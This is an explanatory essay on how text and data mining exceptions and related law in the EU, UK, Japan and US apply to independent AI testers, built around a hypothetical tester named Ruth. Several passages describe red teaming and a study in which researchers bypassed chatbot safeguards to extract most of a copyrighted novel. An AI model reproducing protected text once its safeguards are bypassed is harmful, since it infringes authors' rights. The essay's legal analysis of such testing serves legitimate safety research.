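# Text and data mining exceptions and the legal position of independent AI safety research

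## What independent testers do and which laws apply

Text and data mining (TDM) is the use of software to analyse text or data in bulk and produce information from it, such as patterns, trends and correlations. This usually involves copying the material first, and copying a protected work normally requires the owner's permission. Several legal systems have TDM exceptions, which let people make these copies without permission. The EU adopted its current rules in 2019, three years before ChatGPT appeared, with scientific research and commercial data analysis in mind.

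People who test AI systems now depend on the same kind of copying. An independent tester is a person or organisation outside the developer that tests an AI system, whether or not the developer asked for the test. The main reason for wanting independent testers is that trustworthy risk assessment benefits from "a lack of commercial and contractual entanglement with AI developers", according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which the state's governor commissioned.

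Copyright is only part of testers' legal position. They also use a developer's service under the developer's terms, often while trying to make the service misbehave. Even if a tester copies every text lawfully, the developer can still close her account or threaten legal action.

### One tester, three tasks

Ruth, a hypothetical tester, runs a small nonprofit with two colleagues. Her only link to the developer of a popular chatbot is an ordinary paid account. She wants to know how much of other people's writing the chatbot will reproduce and how hard it is to make it produce content the developer prohibits.

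Task (a) is to build an evaluation corpus, a collection of texts for testing a model. Ruth copies 1,000 news articles and book passages into it to compare them with the chatbot's output. She gets the articles through a subscription and has bought the books as e-books. The texts belong to publishers and authors, who could sue her for infringement, and the newspaper could also cancel her subscription. The chatbot's developer has no rights in this material.

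For task (b) she writes a script that sends the chatbot 50,000 prompts and saves the answers. The developer may well object to her copying the model's outputs. Its terms may restrict automated collection, and a competitor would want the same kind of data for distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The developer can suspend her account without going to court, or sue her for breach of contract. Copyright owners are also affected if the answers contain their text.

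In task (c), red teaming, Ruth deliberately tries to get prohibited output from the chatbot and then publishes the results. She copies very little, only her own transcripts, but this task is the most likely to anger the developer. The developer could suspend her account, sue her, or complain to prosecutors that she accessed its computers without authorisation. A publisher might also object if her transcripts reprint long passages of a novel. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) points out that some output, particularly images and video, is illegal to generate in some countries, even for red teaming.

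Real projects combine these tasks. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) used books as reference texts, queried four commercial chatbots in August and September 2025, and measured how much of each book came back nearly word for word. After bypassing safeguards, they recovered 95.8% of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 4.0% from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. They recovered 76.8% from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3 without needing to bypass safeguards. Most of their experiments on eleven copyrighted books yielded 10% or less. They reported their findings to the four companies and waited 90 days before publishing. The full text comparisons they released are of *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain, which avoids the reprinting problem that Ruth would face in task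 (c).

### Five layers of law

Copyright gives authors and publishers exclusive rights over their works, above all the right to copy them, and courts can award substantial damages for infringement. It does not cover bare facts, and the recitals of *Directive (EU) 2019/790 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which contains the EU's TDM exceptions, confirm that mining them requires no authorisation under copyright. Model outputs are a harder case. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, *GEMA v. OpenAI*, in which the court found that both text extracted from a model and the memorised text inside it can be infringing copies. The ruling was under appeal when they wrote.

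The EU and the UK have a database right that can apply where copyright does not, because it protects investment rather than creativity. Under the chapter of the EU's 1996 Database Directive titled *Sui Generis Right*, anyone who invests substantially in obtaining, verifying or presenting a database's contents can stop others from extracting or reusing a substantial part of them. Going slowly does not necessarily help Ruth, because the same chapter forbids repeated and systematic taking of small parts where this conflicts with normal exploitation of the database or unreasonably harms its maker. EUR-Lex, the EU's law portal, defines a database as a systematically arranged collection of independent items that people can access individually. A newspaper's searchable archive easily fits this definition, but a chatbot seems to fit it poorly because it composes its answers on request.

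Ruth deals with contract law more often than any other kind. By opening an account, she accepts the developer's terms of service, which normally incorporate a usage policy listing forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of what red teamers do, and that companies could respond by closing accounts or going to court. They describe an artist who showed that the image generator Midjourney had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or refund, which cost him hundreds of dollars.

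Computer-access law began as law against hacking. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), penalises access to a computer without authorisation or beyond what the user's authorisation allows. Prosecutors can bring charges under it and victims can bring civil claims, according to *Cybercrime*, the Congressional Research Service's overview of the statute. It is contested whether merely breaking a website's terms makes access unauthorised. OpenAI has already tried this argument against the *New York Times*, which had sued it for copyright infringement, alleging that the newspaper's tests of OpenAI's model amounted to hacking.

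Anti-circumvention law concerns technical locks. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), as printed in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, forbids circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. The standard example is encryption like that on Ruth's e-books. She could break this law by removing the encryption, even to copy a passage that copyright itself would let her copy. A more speculative claim is that a chatbot's safety filters are also such a measure, so that getting past them in task (c) is circumvention.

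Data protection law applies alongside all five wherever the articles or outputs contain personal information, and the EU's TDM exceptions do not displace it.

| Layer | (a) Copy 1,000 texts | (b) Collect 50,000 outputs | (c) Red-team and publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Yes | Where outputs repeat protected text | Where published transcripts repeat protected text |
| Database right (EU and UK) | Yes, if the texts come from an archive | Doubtful | Doubtful |
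| Contract | Yes, through subscription and website terms | Yes | Yes |
| Computer-access law | Only if she gets round a login | Contested | Contested |
| Anti-circumvention law | Yes, if she breaks an e-book lock or paywall | Unlikely | Contested |

### What a TDM exception removes

A copyright exception removes certain acts from the owner's exclusive right to copy, so the owner cannot sue for infringement of that right when someone does them. Article 3 of the European Union's 2019 directive, the exception for scientific research, requires member states to provide an exception to the reproduction right in copyright, the separate right of press publishers, and the copyright and database right in databases. The list does not include contract or computer-access law.

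If Ruth qualifies for the exception, the newspaper can no longer sue her for infringement over the 1,000 copies. But the developer never had a claim over those copies, and the exception doesn't affect its complaints about her script and her red teaming. The same is true of the flexible exceptions in US and Japanese law, which also limit only copyright.

Article 7 of the directive makes any contract term contrary to the research exception unenforceable, so the newspaper cannot use its subscription terms to prohibit mining that Article 3 allows. Article 7 does not affect a term against jailbreaking, because such a term does not stop anyone from mining a text. For task (a), Ruth needs lawful access to the works. The exception lets her make copies and extractions but gives her no right to post the corpus online. The directive also keeps the legal protection of technical locks, but requires member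 states to act if rightholders offer researchers no way past them.

Task (c) may not be text and data mining, which the directive defines as an automated technique "aimed at analysing text and data in digital form". Typing prompts by hand to see what a chatbot will do probably doesn't meet that definition, though using software to sort Ruth's transcripts afterwards probably does.

### Open-weight and hosted models

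The developer has power over Ruth mainly because her prompts go to its servers. The chatbot in the example is a hosted model, which means that it runs on the developer's machines. She uses it through an account, either on a web page or through an API, an interface that lets programs send it requests. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a policy brief from the university's AI institute, contrasts this with social media, where researchers can look at public posts. To see what a chatbot writes, they need an account, which the company can restrict.

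An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run, because its developer has released its weights, the numbers it learned in training. If Ruth runs one on her own computer, she accesses no one else's machine, so computer-access law doesn't apply. She has no account for the developer to suspend, and nobody else sees her 50,000 outputs. Longpre and colleagues gave this as the reason so much red teaming up to 2024 concentrated on Meta's Llama models. Running models locally also suits large experiments, such as those in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which covered 14 models and 200 books.

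Some legal problems remain even when researchers download the model. Open-weight models come with licences, and Llama 2's ends a user's access if the model's outputs become part of intellectual property litigation, which is a problem for anyone testing whether a model copies. Downloading the model does not change task (a) at all. The 200 books came from Books3, a corpus of nearly 200,000 books that circulated by torrent, and a publisher who objects to copying from such a source will object wherever the model runs. If the reasoning in *GEMA v. OpenAI* holds, downloading a model that has memorised a novel might even count as copying the novel.

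The larger drawback of testing open-weight models is that, as Ahmed and colleagues warn, the results do not automatically carry over to commercial chatbots, which have extra safeguards around the model. If Ruth wants to know what a chatbot with millions of users does, she has to test that chatbot, which means using an account and accepting its terms.

### Invited and uninvited testers

Developers invite some outsiders to test their models under contract. For tasks (b) and (c), that contract helps the tester more than any copyright exception could. The developer has authorised the access, so it can hardly complain of intrusion while the tester stays within the agreed scope. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the parties settle access rights, security, the evaluator's independence and legal protections before work starts. It also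 notes that most invited testing so far has meant querying a model through an API before its release.

In exchange, the developer usually gains some control over publication. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access that Ruth could not buy, including the model's raw reasoning text and a "railfree" version. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it posted.

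More recent arrangements give outside assessors greater access to the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, 2026, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms for its six weeks on site. OpenAI approves the staff, sees the report in advance and can request redactions, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce takes no payment and will disclose which requests for access OpenAI refused. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months and, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new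 AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors' access was very narrow and that none of them could read OpenAI's internal messages.

The developer did not invite Ruth, and her only agreement with it is the standard terms she accepted when she opened her account. Nobody there reviews her findings before she publishes, and nobody has promised not to take action against her afterwards. Her copyright position, however, is much the same as METR's. A developer cannot license work it does not own, so an invited tester who wants to copy 1,000 newspaper articles into a corpus needs an exception or the publishers' permission, just as Ruth does.

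### Four positions

There are four main positions on what, if anything, should change for testers like Ruth. One is that existing copyright exceptions are enough for the research. Another is that testers should get permission first. Supporters of safe harbors want companies to promise not to sue good-faith researchers or suspend their accounts. A fourth group wants legislation to protect the research, so that protection does not depend on a company's promise.

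## The view that research exceptions already cover testing, under EU and UK law

People who think the existing exceptions are enough compare text and data mining to reading. They argue that anyone who may lawfully read a thousand articles may also take notes on them and count their words, and shouldn't need new permission to have a computer do the counting. In a July statement, ALLEA (2026), the federation of European academies of sciences and humanities, argued that researchers with lawful access to works should be able to analyse them by computer "without requiring additional authorisation from rights holders". LIBER, an association of European research libraries, has long campaigned under the slogan "the right to read is the right to mine".

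Supporters can also point out that the EU has already considered making researchers buy licences. White and Bogataj Jančič describe this in their guide to the 2019 directive, written for LIBER and Communia, an association that defends the public domain. In 2012 the European Commission wanted to deal with mining through licences, but it came to think that licensing would hold back data analysis in Europe. In 2016 it proposed an exception instead.

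ALLEA was defending science in general, and its examples include a historian who analyses millions of digitised newspaper pages. It insists that such work differs from training generative AI because the historian is seeking knowledge, not a new model. By that standard, Ruth's work is like the historian's, because she compares a chatbot's answers with a set of texts to produce measurements.

Supporters disagree about how good the present rules are. EARE, a coalition that lobbies for research-friendly copyright law, wants the EU to improve how the exceptions work in practice and sees no need for new legislation. ALLEA thinks the research exception is too narrow, because it benefits only organisations and leaves out unaffiliated scholars, citizen scientists and investigative journalists. It is hard to say whether a three-person nonprofit like Ruth's counts as a research organisation, but suppose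 for now that it does and that she works in the EU.

### The two exceptions in the directive

Both EU exceptions depend on the definition of text and data mining in Article 2(2) of the directive. The definition requires an automated technique aimed at digital text and data, and the purpose must be to generate information. Patterns, trends and correlations are only examples of such information. The definition sets no minimum size and does not require the information to be about the texts themselves, which matters a good deal for testers.

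The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) has a research exception in Article 3 and a general exception in Article 4, which has more conditions.

| | Article 3 | Article 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | Research organisations and cultural heritage institutions, such as libraries and museums | Anyone |
| Permitted acts | Copying works and extracting material from databases | The same, plus copying computer programs |
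| Purpose | Mining for scientific research | Mining for any purpose, including a commercial one |
| Lawful access | Required | Required |
| Storage | With appropriate security, for as long as the research needs it, including to verify results | For as long as the mining needs it |
| Opt-out | None | Owners can reserve their rights, by machine-readable means for online content |

Many tests of AI models use code. Article 3 does not limit the copyright in software, so a university that wants to copy other people's programs into a coding test has to rely on Article 4, which lets rightholders opt out.

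Article 3 is far better for Ruth's articles and books, because a newspaper cannot opt out of it or override it by contract. A company that tests chatbots for paying clients could normally rely only on Article 4, so it would have to leave out every work whose owner has reserved the right to mine it. *Key Issues* (2026), a summary of the licensing nonprofit Creative Commons' demands to the Commission, says that there is no agreed standard for these reservations and that a work's copyright status is hard to determine.

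### What the courts have decided so far

The closest precedent for Ruth is a German case about a photograph. LAION, a nonprofit in Hamburg, built a free dataset of more than five billion links to online images, each with a text description. To check the descriptions, its software downloaded the images, compared each one with its text and discarded the pairs that matched poorly. One of the images was a watermarked preview of a photograph by Robert Kneschke, from the website of a stock photo agency. The agency's terms prohibited automated downloading, and Kneschke sued LAION.

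The Hamburg Regional Court dismissed his claim in September 2024. It considered checking whether an image matches its description to be mining, because the check analyses data to find correlations. The court also accepted that LAION was doing scientific research, because it assembled the dataset so that people could learn something from it later, even though assembling a dataset may yield no discovery by itself. It did not matter that companies could also use the dataset, since LAION gave it away. The judges doubted whether LAION could also have relied on the general exception, because modern software might be able to read a reservation written in ordinary English, but they did not have to decide the point.

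Kneschke appealed, and Hamburg's Higher Regional Court ruled against him in December 2025. It held that both exceptions protected LAION. The court found that Kneschke had not shown that software available in 2021, when LAION made its copy, could reliably interpret an opt-out written in ordinary prose. It allowed a further appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

Ruth's comparison of a chatbot's answers with passages from books looks a lot like LAION's comparison of images with captions, because in both, software measures how closely two things match. The ruling on opt-outs will be less useful to a commercial tester who starts copying today, because current language models can easily read a website's terms. The case also concerned only the download, and Kneschke did not ask the courts to decide whether anyone could train a model on the dataset.

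The Munich Regional Court came closer to that question in *GEMA v. OpenAI* in November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and music publishers in Germany, had used simple prompts to ask OpenAI's chatbot for the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, and had received recognisable lyrics. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, that the mining exception covered its training, and that users are responsible for what they prompt a chatbot to produce.

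The court agreed that the exception covers copies a developer makes to analyse works for training. It refused to apply the exception to lyrics that remain in the model afterwards, because a model that can reproduce a song contains the song itself, not just information about it. The court held OpenAI responsible for the model's answers because such simple prompts had produced them.

GEMA was itself an uninvited tester, and its evidence consisted of prompts and outputs. The court held OpenAI responsible for the outputs partly because GEMA's prompts were so simple. That reasoning is reassuring for anyone who asks a chatbot a plain question and gets a protected text back, but less so for Ruth if she needs an elaborate jailbreak to extract a novel. It is also uncertain how far the ruling on memorised text extends. The Kluwer Copyright Blog's *A Blind Spot at the Heart of EU Copyright and AI Policymaking?*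 treats the case as a possible exception, since models do not contain most of the works they trained on in any recoverable form.

In the first generative AI case to reach the EU's highest court, Like Company, a Hungarian operator of news portals, sued Google over answers that its chatbot Gemini gave in 2023 and 2024. As Rijo (2026) recounts in *Google's Gemini can infringe press rights in 2 ways*, the company's example was an article about a singer who wanted to bring freshwater dolphins to an aquarium at Lake Balaton. When a user asked for a summary, Gemini's answer included a 25-metre pool that the article never mentioned. Like Company relied on the separate right of press publishers rather than on copyright. The Budapest court asked the Court of Justice four questions, two about training models and two about chatbots' answers.

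Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the Court, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026. He thought the Court should not answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, and because training is not an "online use" of a press publication. He answered them anyway for completeness, concluding that training does involve copying protected works but that Article 4 generally permits it. He saw nothing that required a narrower reading of Article 4 in the three-step test, which allows exceptions only in special cases that do not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work and do not unreasonably harm its owner.

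*EuGH-Gutachten* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes two limits: developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources or bypass technical protection, and they must respect opt-outs. Szpunar accepts robots.txt, the file that lists which parts of a website automated visitors should not access, as a valid way to opt out. He would also accept a reservation in a site's terms if current crawlers can reliably interpret it, which is consistent with the Hamburg appeal court's focus on what software could do when LAION made its copy.

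One argument for this view is that if copying millions of works to build a commercial product is mining, then copying a thousand works to measure that product must be mining too. The argument has some force, particularly against the view that the exceptions cover only simple word counts. But it relies on a passage in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) that Szpunar himself considered unnecessary to the case, and he warns that some of his views on such matters are provisional. Other lawyers read the exceptions more narrowly. The European Copyright Society (2025), a group of copyright scholars, thinks that they can cover some of the operations involved in training a generative model, and the IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test) don't allow all unlicensed AI* (2025) argues that the exceptions' own terms, apart from the three-step test, exclude some AI development.

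Szpunar's opinion does not bind the judges, who were just starting their deliberations when the Court of Justice of the EU announced it in *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026). No judgment had appeared by early December. If the judges follow his advice, they will not address training in this case. They may be able to address it later, because two more Hungarian cases on generative AI are pending, as João Pedro Quintais notes in the Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar's Opinion in Like Company* (2026).

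### Building a test set under the exceptions

Collecting the articles is the easy part of Ruth's task (a). Her subscription gives her lawful access, and copying the articles so that software can compare them with a chatbot's output is copying for text and data mining. Under the Hamburg courts' reading, building the corpus can count as research even before she runs any tests. Article 3 lets the newspaper protect the security and integrity of its servers, as long as its measures go no further than necessary. The newspaper could probably slow down a script that downloads the whole archive overnight, but it would struggle to justify blocking a download of a few hundred articles.

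The e-books are harder to use because they are encrypted. White and Bogataj Jančič write that technical protection cannot stop researchers from using Article 3, but Ruth still may not remove the encryption herself. She has to follow whatever procedure her country has set up, which may take longer than the test. Typing in the passages or scanning a printed copy would avoid the encryption.

Article 3 also lets Ruth store the corpus, with appropriate security, for further research and so that others can verify her results. This suits AI testing, where the same test set is useful each time a developer releases a new model. Under Article 4, a tester may keep copies only for as long as the mining requires. A testing company could argue that its mining never ends because there is always another model to test, but a publisher would surely object if the company kept its copies for ten years.

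The definition of text and data mining is harder to apply when the texts are used to test a model, because "testing" covers several different activities. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot to recite a chapter, saves the answer, and runs a program that counts how many words match the book. Ahmed and colleagues did this at a larger scale. The program analyses two digital texts and generates information about the correlation between them, which seems to meet every part of the definition.

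Now suppose Ruth pastes an article into the chatbot to find out whether it summarises the facts correctly. She wants to learn about the chatbot and uses the article as a stimulus, much as a psychologist shows a photograph to a volunteer. A publisher could argue that she is therefore analysing the chatbot, not the article. Ruth could reply that the article and the summary are both text, that a script compares them, and that the definition of text and data mining doesn't limit what the resulting information may be about. Her reply seems stronger when software does the comparing, and weak when she reads the summary herself and decides whether she likes it.

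Some tests need no exception. If Ruth reads the articles and writes her own questions about the events in them, she has taken only facts. Szpunar makes the same point about press publishers, whose right protects the way the news is presented but not the news itself.

Sending passages as prompts is a further problem because it puts a copy on the developer's server. Article 3 covers copies that research organisations make, and the developer of a commercial chatbot is probably not one. If the developer keeps Ruth's passages and trains its next model on them, it needs its own legal basis, presumably Article 4, and the publisher may already have opted out. The publisher could also question whether Ruth stored the text with appropriate security, since she gave it to a company she doesn't control. She can answer these objections better if she sends short extracts and uses an account on which the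 developer agrees not to retain prompts. If she runs an open-weight model on her own computer, the passages never leave it.

The Kluwer Copyright Blog calls the use of works as inputs to a finished model legally "much less settled" than training. Szpunar's opinion offers some guidance by analogy. Where a chatbot fetches an article to answer a question, he would treat the publisher's right as engaged only if the chatbot got round a technical barrier such as a paywall, or if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that nobody needs the original any more. On that approach, a summarisation test with articles from a paid subscription looks fairly safe, but a test designed to make the chatbot repeat an article at length does not. However, Szpunar was writing about press publishers' rights against a chatbot's provider, and a novelist who sues a tester for copyright infringement would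 be bringing a different claim.

Neither exception lets Ruth publish the corpus, because posting texts on a website is communication to the public, which remains the copyright owner's exclusive right. This bothers researchers, because nobody can properly repeat a test without the test set. Creative Commons wants the EU to clarify Article 3 so that it includes a right to share the datasets researchers have mined.

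Until that happens, Ruth has a few partial solutions. She can publish a list of the works and the exact location of each passage, so that another researcher with lawful access can rebuild the corpus. LAION did something similar by releasing links instead of images. She can also quote short extracts in her report under the quotation exception. National law may allow limited sharing too. Germany, for example, lets non-commercial researchers share mined copies with a defined group of collaborators for joint research, and with individual outsiders who check the quality of the work, but access must end when the project or the check does.

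### Lawful access and shadow libraries

Ruth paid for her texts, but some researchers want to mine collections that nobody could realistically buy. In 2025, Antoine Mazières and Thierry Poibeau released MajinBook, a catalogue of more than half a million English-language books, to let scholars study literature on a scale that licensed collections do not allow. They built it by linking records from shadow libraries (websites such as Library Genesis and Z-Library that distribute pirated books) to dates, genres and ratings from the review site Goodreads. They relied on Article 3, so they have to argue that a researcher can have lawful access to a book on a pirate site.

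The directive doesn't define lawful access, which leaves some room for the argument. Its recitals mention open-access policies, contracts, "other lawful means" and content freely available online. The European Copyright Society's *The concept of lawful access and its implications for user freedoms* rejects the idea that access is lawful only when the owner has authorised it. An exception exists so that people can act without authorisation, so requiring authorisation before it can apply would be circular. The paper also argues that scientific research deserves special treatment, and that courts should not impose disproportionate duties on researchers to verify their sources.

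That helps a researcher who downloads a large collection in good faith and later finds some pirated items in it, but it is much less help to one who knowingly chooses a shadow library. The Court of Justice has been strict about sources under other exceptions. It held in *ACI Adam* in 2014 that the private copying exception did not cover copies from unlawful sources, and it later applied similar reasoning to libraries' lending of e-books. According to Verfassungsblog (2025), a forum for legal scholars, the unlawfulness of the source was decisive, regardless of what the user knew. Szpunar's opinion would also bar developers who rely on Article 4 from using obviously illegal sources, and Cornelißen's account of the opinion specifically mentions shadow libraries.

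MajinBook's reading of Article 3 is therefore probably wrong under current EU law, at least for copying the books themselves. Publishing a catalogue of titles, dates and ratings raises fewer problems because these are mostly facts, though the database right may still protect a collection of them.

This is a loss for AI testing. Some developers have trained models on pirated collections such as Books3, and the most direct way to find out what a model has memorized from such a collection is to compare its output with the files themselves. The researchers who tested open-weight models on 200 books from Books3 did this. A European team that wanted to repeat their work under Article 3 would be safer buying the books or borrowing them from a library, which is feasible for 200 books but would be impractical for 200,000.

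The GEMA ruling could also count against Ruth. If a chatbot infringes copyright by reciting a song, the lyrics in her saved outputs come from an infringing source, and a strict court could say she never had lawful access to them. She would argue that she got the answers through her own paid account, without bypassing anything. Owning a lawful copy of the songs would strengthen her position further.

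### What the Commission's review could change

The Commission is reviewing how the 2019 directive has worked, including the mining exceptions. It is also considering a new copyright law, for which it invited evidence between May 18 and June 25 (European Commission, 2026). The Kluwer Copyright Blog expected the review to leave the directive's text unchanged and any changes to come through the new law. A more detailed consultation followed in September. According to The Brussels Times' *EU probes copyright dilemmas from AI to live-event piracy in new consultation* (2026), it covered copyright and scientific research as well as AI, and it closed on November 3, the day of Szpunar's opinion.

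The part about research could help testers more than any change to Article 3. A 2001 EU directive lets member states allow non-commercial uses of works for scientific research that go beyond mining. Because this exception is optional, countries have implemented it differently, and a team spread over three countries may face three sets of rules. The Commission is considering whether to clarify or further harmonise it. Creative Commons wants a broad exception that every member state must adopt, that neither contracts nor technical locks can override, and that allows partnerships with companies. Such an exception could cover steps that don't fit the definition of mining well, such as using an article as a prompt or sharing a corpus with another laboratory. ALLEA's proposal to extend Article 3 to everyone who does bona fide scientific research would not help with prompts, but Ruth would no longer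 have to argue that her nonprofit qualifies.

For commercial testers, the opt-out matters more. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) describes a study of a central register in which owners could record their reservations, with digital fingerprints to recognise the works. Such a register would make it much easier to find out which works are reserved, but it might also lead many more owners to opt out. The wording of a reservation could matter too. Cornelißen mentions a new robots.txt signal against AI training that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft intend to respect. Because testing a model is not training it, a publisher who uses only that signal has arguably left testers free to copy.

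The European Parliament, however, declared in March 2026 that the existing rules cannot cope with generative AI. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that in November eleven governments asked the Commission to propose new legislation to protect copyright. They are concerned about AI companies, not testers like Ruth. But the Kluwer Copyright Blog criticises the Commission for treating the "use of works by AI" as a single thing, when training a model is quite different from feeding works into a finished one. This vagueness could harm testers. If a new law required payment whenever someone used a protected work as an input to a model, it would apply to Ruth's prompts unless the drafters excluded them.

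### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before it had to implement the directive and has never adopted Articles 3 and 4. It has an older and shorter exception, section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, which Parliament added in 2014. A person with lawful access to a work may copy it to carry out "a computational analysis of anything recorded in the work", if the sole purpose is non-commercial research.

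Section 29A applies to any person, so if Ruth moved to London she would not have to show that her nonprofit is a research organisation. ALLEA is asking the EU for roughly this rule. The permitted purpose is narrower, though, because the research must be non-commercial. A company selling audits of chatbots gets nothing from the section, and even Ruth could have difficulty if a developer paid her to run the test. Copyright owners cannot opt out of the exception or override it by contract.

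Each copy needs a sufficient acknowledgement, normally the title and author, unless this is impossible for practical or other reasons. A spreadsheet would probably be enough for 1,000 articles and book passages, but a researcher with a few million scraped web pages could reasonably argue that acknowledgement is impossible.

The rule on passing copies on is stricter than anything in Article 3. Ruth infringes copyright if she transfers a copy to anyone else without the owner's permission, or uses it for any other purpose. She therefore cannot publish the corpus, give it to a colleague at another institution who wants to check her results, or reuse it for a paying client, even though she made the copies lawfully. A publisher could also argue that she transfers a copy when she sends a passage to a developer's server in a prompt. A court might find that reading too literal for a paragraph or two,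 but Ruth would be at greater risk if she uploaded whole books.

The words "recorded in the work" also cause some difficulty. Counting the matches between a chatbot's answer and a novel is an analysis of something recorded in the novel. Using a news article to test whether a chatbot can summarise it fits that description less well than it fits the EU's looser one. Section 29A is an exception only to copyright, so the UK database right still applies if Ruth takes a substantial part of a newspaper's archive.

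An English court has ruled more favourably for AI developers than the Munich court on whether a model itself infringes copyright. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, in November 2025, the High Court held that an image generator was not an "infringing copy" of the pictures used in its training, because the model did not store them. On that reasoning, a British tester who downloads an open-weight model faces less legal risk than a German one, though the case did not involve a language model that outputs the full lyrics of songs.

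In December 2024 the UK government opened a consultation in which it preferred a much broader exception than section 29A. Much like Article 4, it would have covered commercial as well as non-commercial mining and let owners opt out by reserving their rights. In its March 2026 report on copyright and AI, the government said it no longer preferred this option. Ruth can still rely on section 29A, which gives her close to what she needs to collect and store her texts. The change matters more to commercial testers. A London company that audits chatbots for banks has to license articles that a nonprofit can copy without permission.

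## The view that flexible exceptions cover testing, under Japanese and US law

People who favour flexible exceptions think British law is wrong to treat Ruth and a commercial auditor differently when they copy the same articles for the same test. They think the law should depend on why someone copies. When a tester copies an article so that software can compare it with a chatbot's answers, nobody reads the copy instead of buying the newspaper, whether the tester is a university, an auditing firm or a student.

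Supporters of this view can add that legislators are bad at predicting what researchers will need. In the EU, for example, it is unclear whether prompting counts as mining. A rule based on purpose doesn't need amending for each new technique. Japan and the United States both have such a rule. Japan's parliament wrote a general principle into its Copyright Act in 2018 and listed examples beneath it. American judges developed fair use case by case from the 1840s, and Congress put it into statute in 1976 without trying to define in advance which uses qualify.

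### Non-enjoyment use in Japan

Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, in force since January 2019, lets anyone use a work in any way, as far as necessary, if the purpose is neither to enjoy the thoughts or feelings it expresses nor to let someone else enjoy them. This exception for non-enjoyment use is based on the idea that people pay to read, watch or hear an author's works, so copying that gives nobody this experience does not compete with what the author sells.

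One example the article lists is testing for the development or practical use of technology that records works or otherwise exploits them, such as running a film through a new video recorder to see whether the picture is sharp. Another is data analysis, which means extracting, comparing, classifying or otherwise statistically analysing the language, sounds or images in a large number of works. The article also covers computer processing in which no person perceives what the work expresses.

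Ruth's work fits the data analysis category better than technical testing, because she isn't developing a chatbot or bringing one to market. Her software compares the language of 1,000 texts with the language of a chatbot's answers. A tester with only five texts might not have enough works for that category, but he could still rely on the general principle, because the list is not exhaustive.

The article lacks most of the conditions that caused trouble in Europe. Ruth doesn't have to be a research organisation, the auditing company may charge its clients, owners cannot opt out, and lawful access isn't mentioned. The article also permits every kind of use, whereas the EU and UK exceptions permit little more than copying. Ruth could therefore send passages to a developer's server in her prompts, or give her corpus to another laboratory that wants to repeat the test, which would infringe copyright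 in London. She could not post the corpus on a public website, because people would read the texts there in the ordinary way.

Under a proviso, Article 30-4 does not apply if the use would unreasonably prejudice the copyright owner's interests, given the nature and purpose of the work and the way it is used. The standard example is a database that a company sells for data analysis. Anyone who copies it for that purpose takes what the company sells. The nearest equivalent in AI testing is a commercial test set. If a publisher sells exam questions to companies for measuring their models, a tester who copies the questions to measure a model is in the same position, even though nobody reads them for enjoyment.

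It is unclear how far the proviso extends beyond such cases. Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite it as a limit on the Japanese exception and start from the premise that training without authorisation infringes copyright, in Japan as elsewhere. That premise seems too strong for Japanese law, since the exception grants a broad permission and withdraws it only where the harm is unreasonable. Their own literature survey describes Japan's framework as the more permissive one.

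Article 30-4 does little for Ruth when she publishes, because people will read her report. Article 47-5 fills part of the gap by letting someone who analyses data by computer and provides the results to others include minor extracts from works that are already public, so long as the extracts merely accompany the results. Search engines rely on this to display a few words around each hit, and plagiarism checkers rely on it to show matching sentences. Ruth could print a sentence from a novel beside the chatbot's version of it, but probably not a chapter. She could not use extracts from a work that she knew someone had put online illegally, and Article 47-5 has its own proviso about unreasonable prejudice.

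### When a test also serves enjoyment

A rule based on purpose is hard to apply when someone has two purposes at once. Suppose Ruth asks the chatbot to recite a short story and a script counts the words that match the original. Nobody needs to read the story. Now suppose she asks forty volunteers to read both the original and the chatbot's retelling and rate how much they like each one. Her own purpose is still measurement, but it depends on the volunteers experiencing the story, so Article 30-4 probably does not cover the copies she gives them.

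Human checkers are an intermediate case. A checker who compares two texts line by line for matches is like an engineer who watches a film to test a recorder. She perceives the work, but her purpose isn't to follow the story. If Ruth posts the recited story on her website to show visitors how good the chatbot's memory is, she has given them the story to read, whatever her motives.

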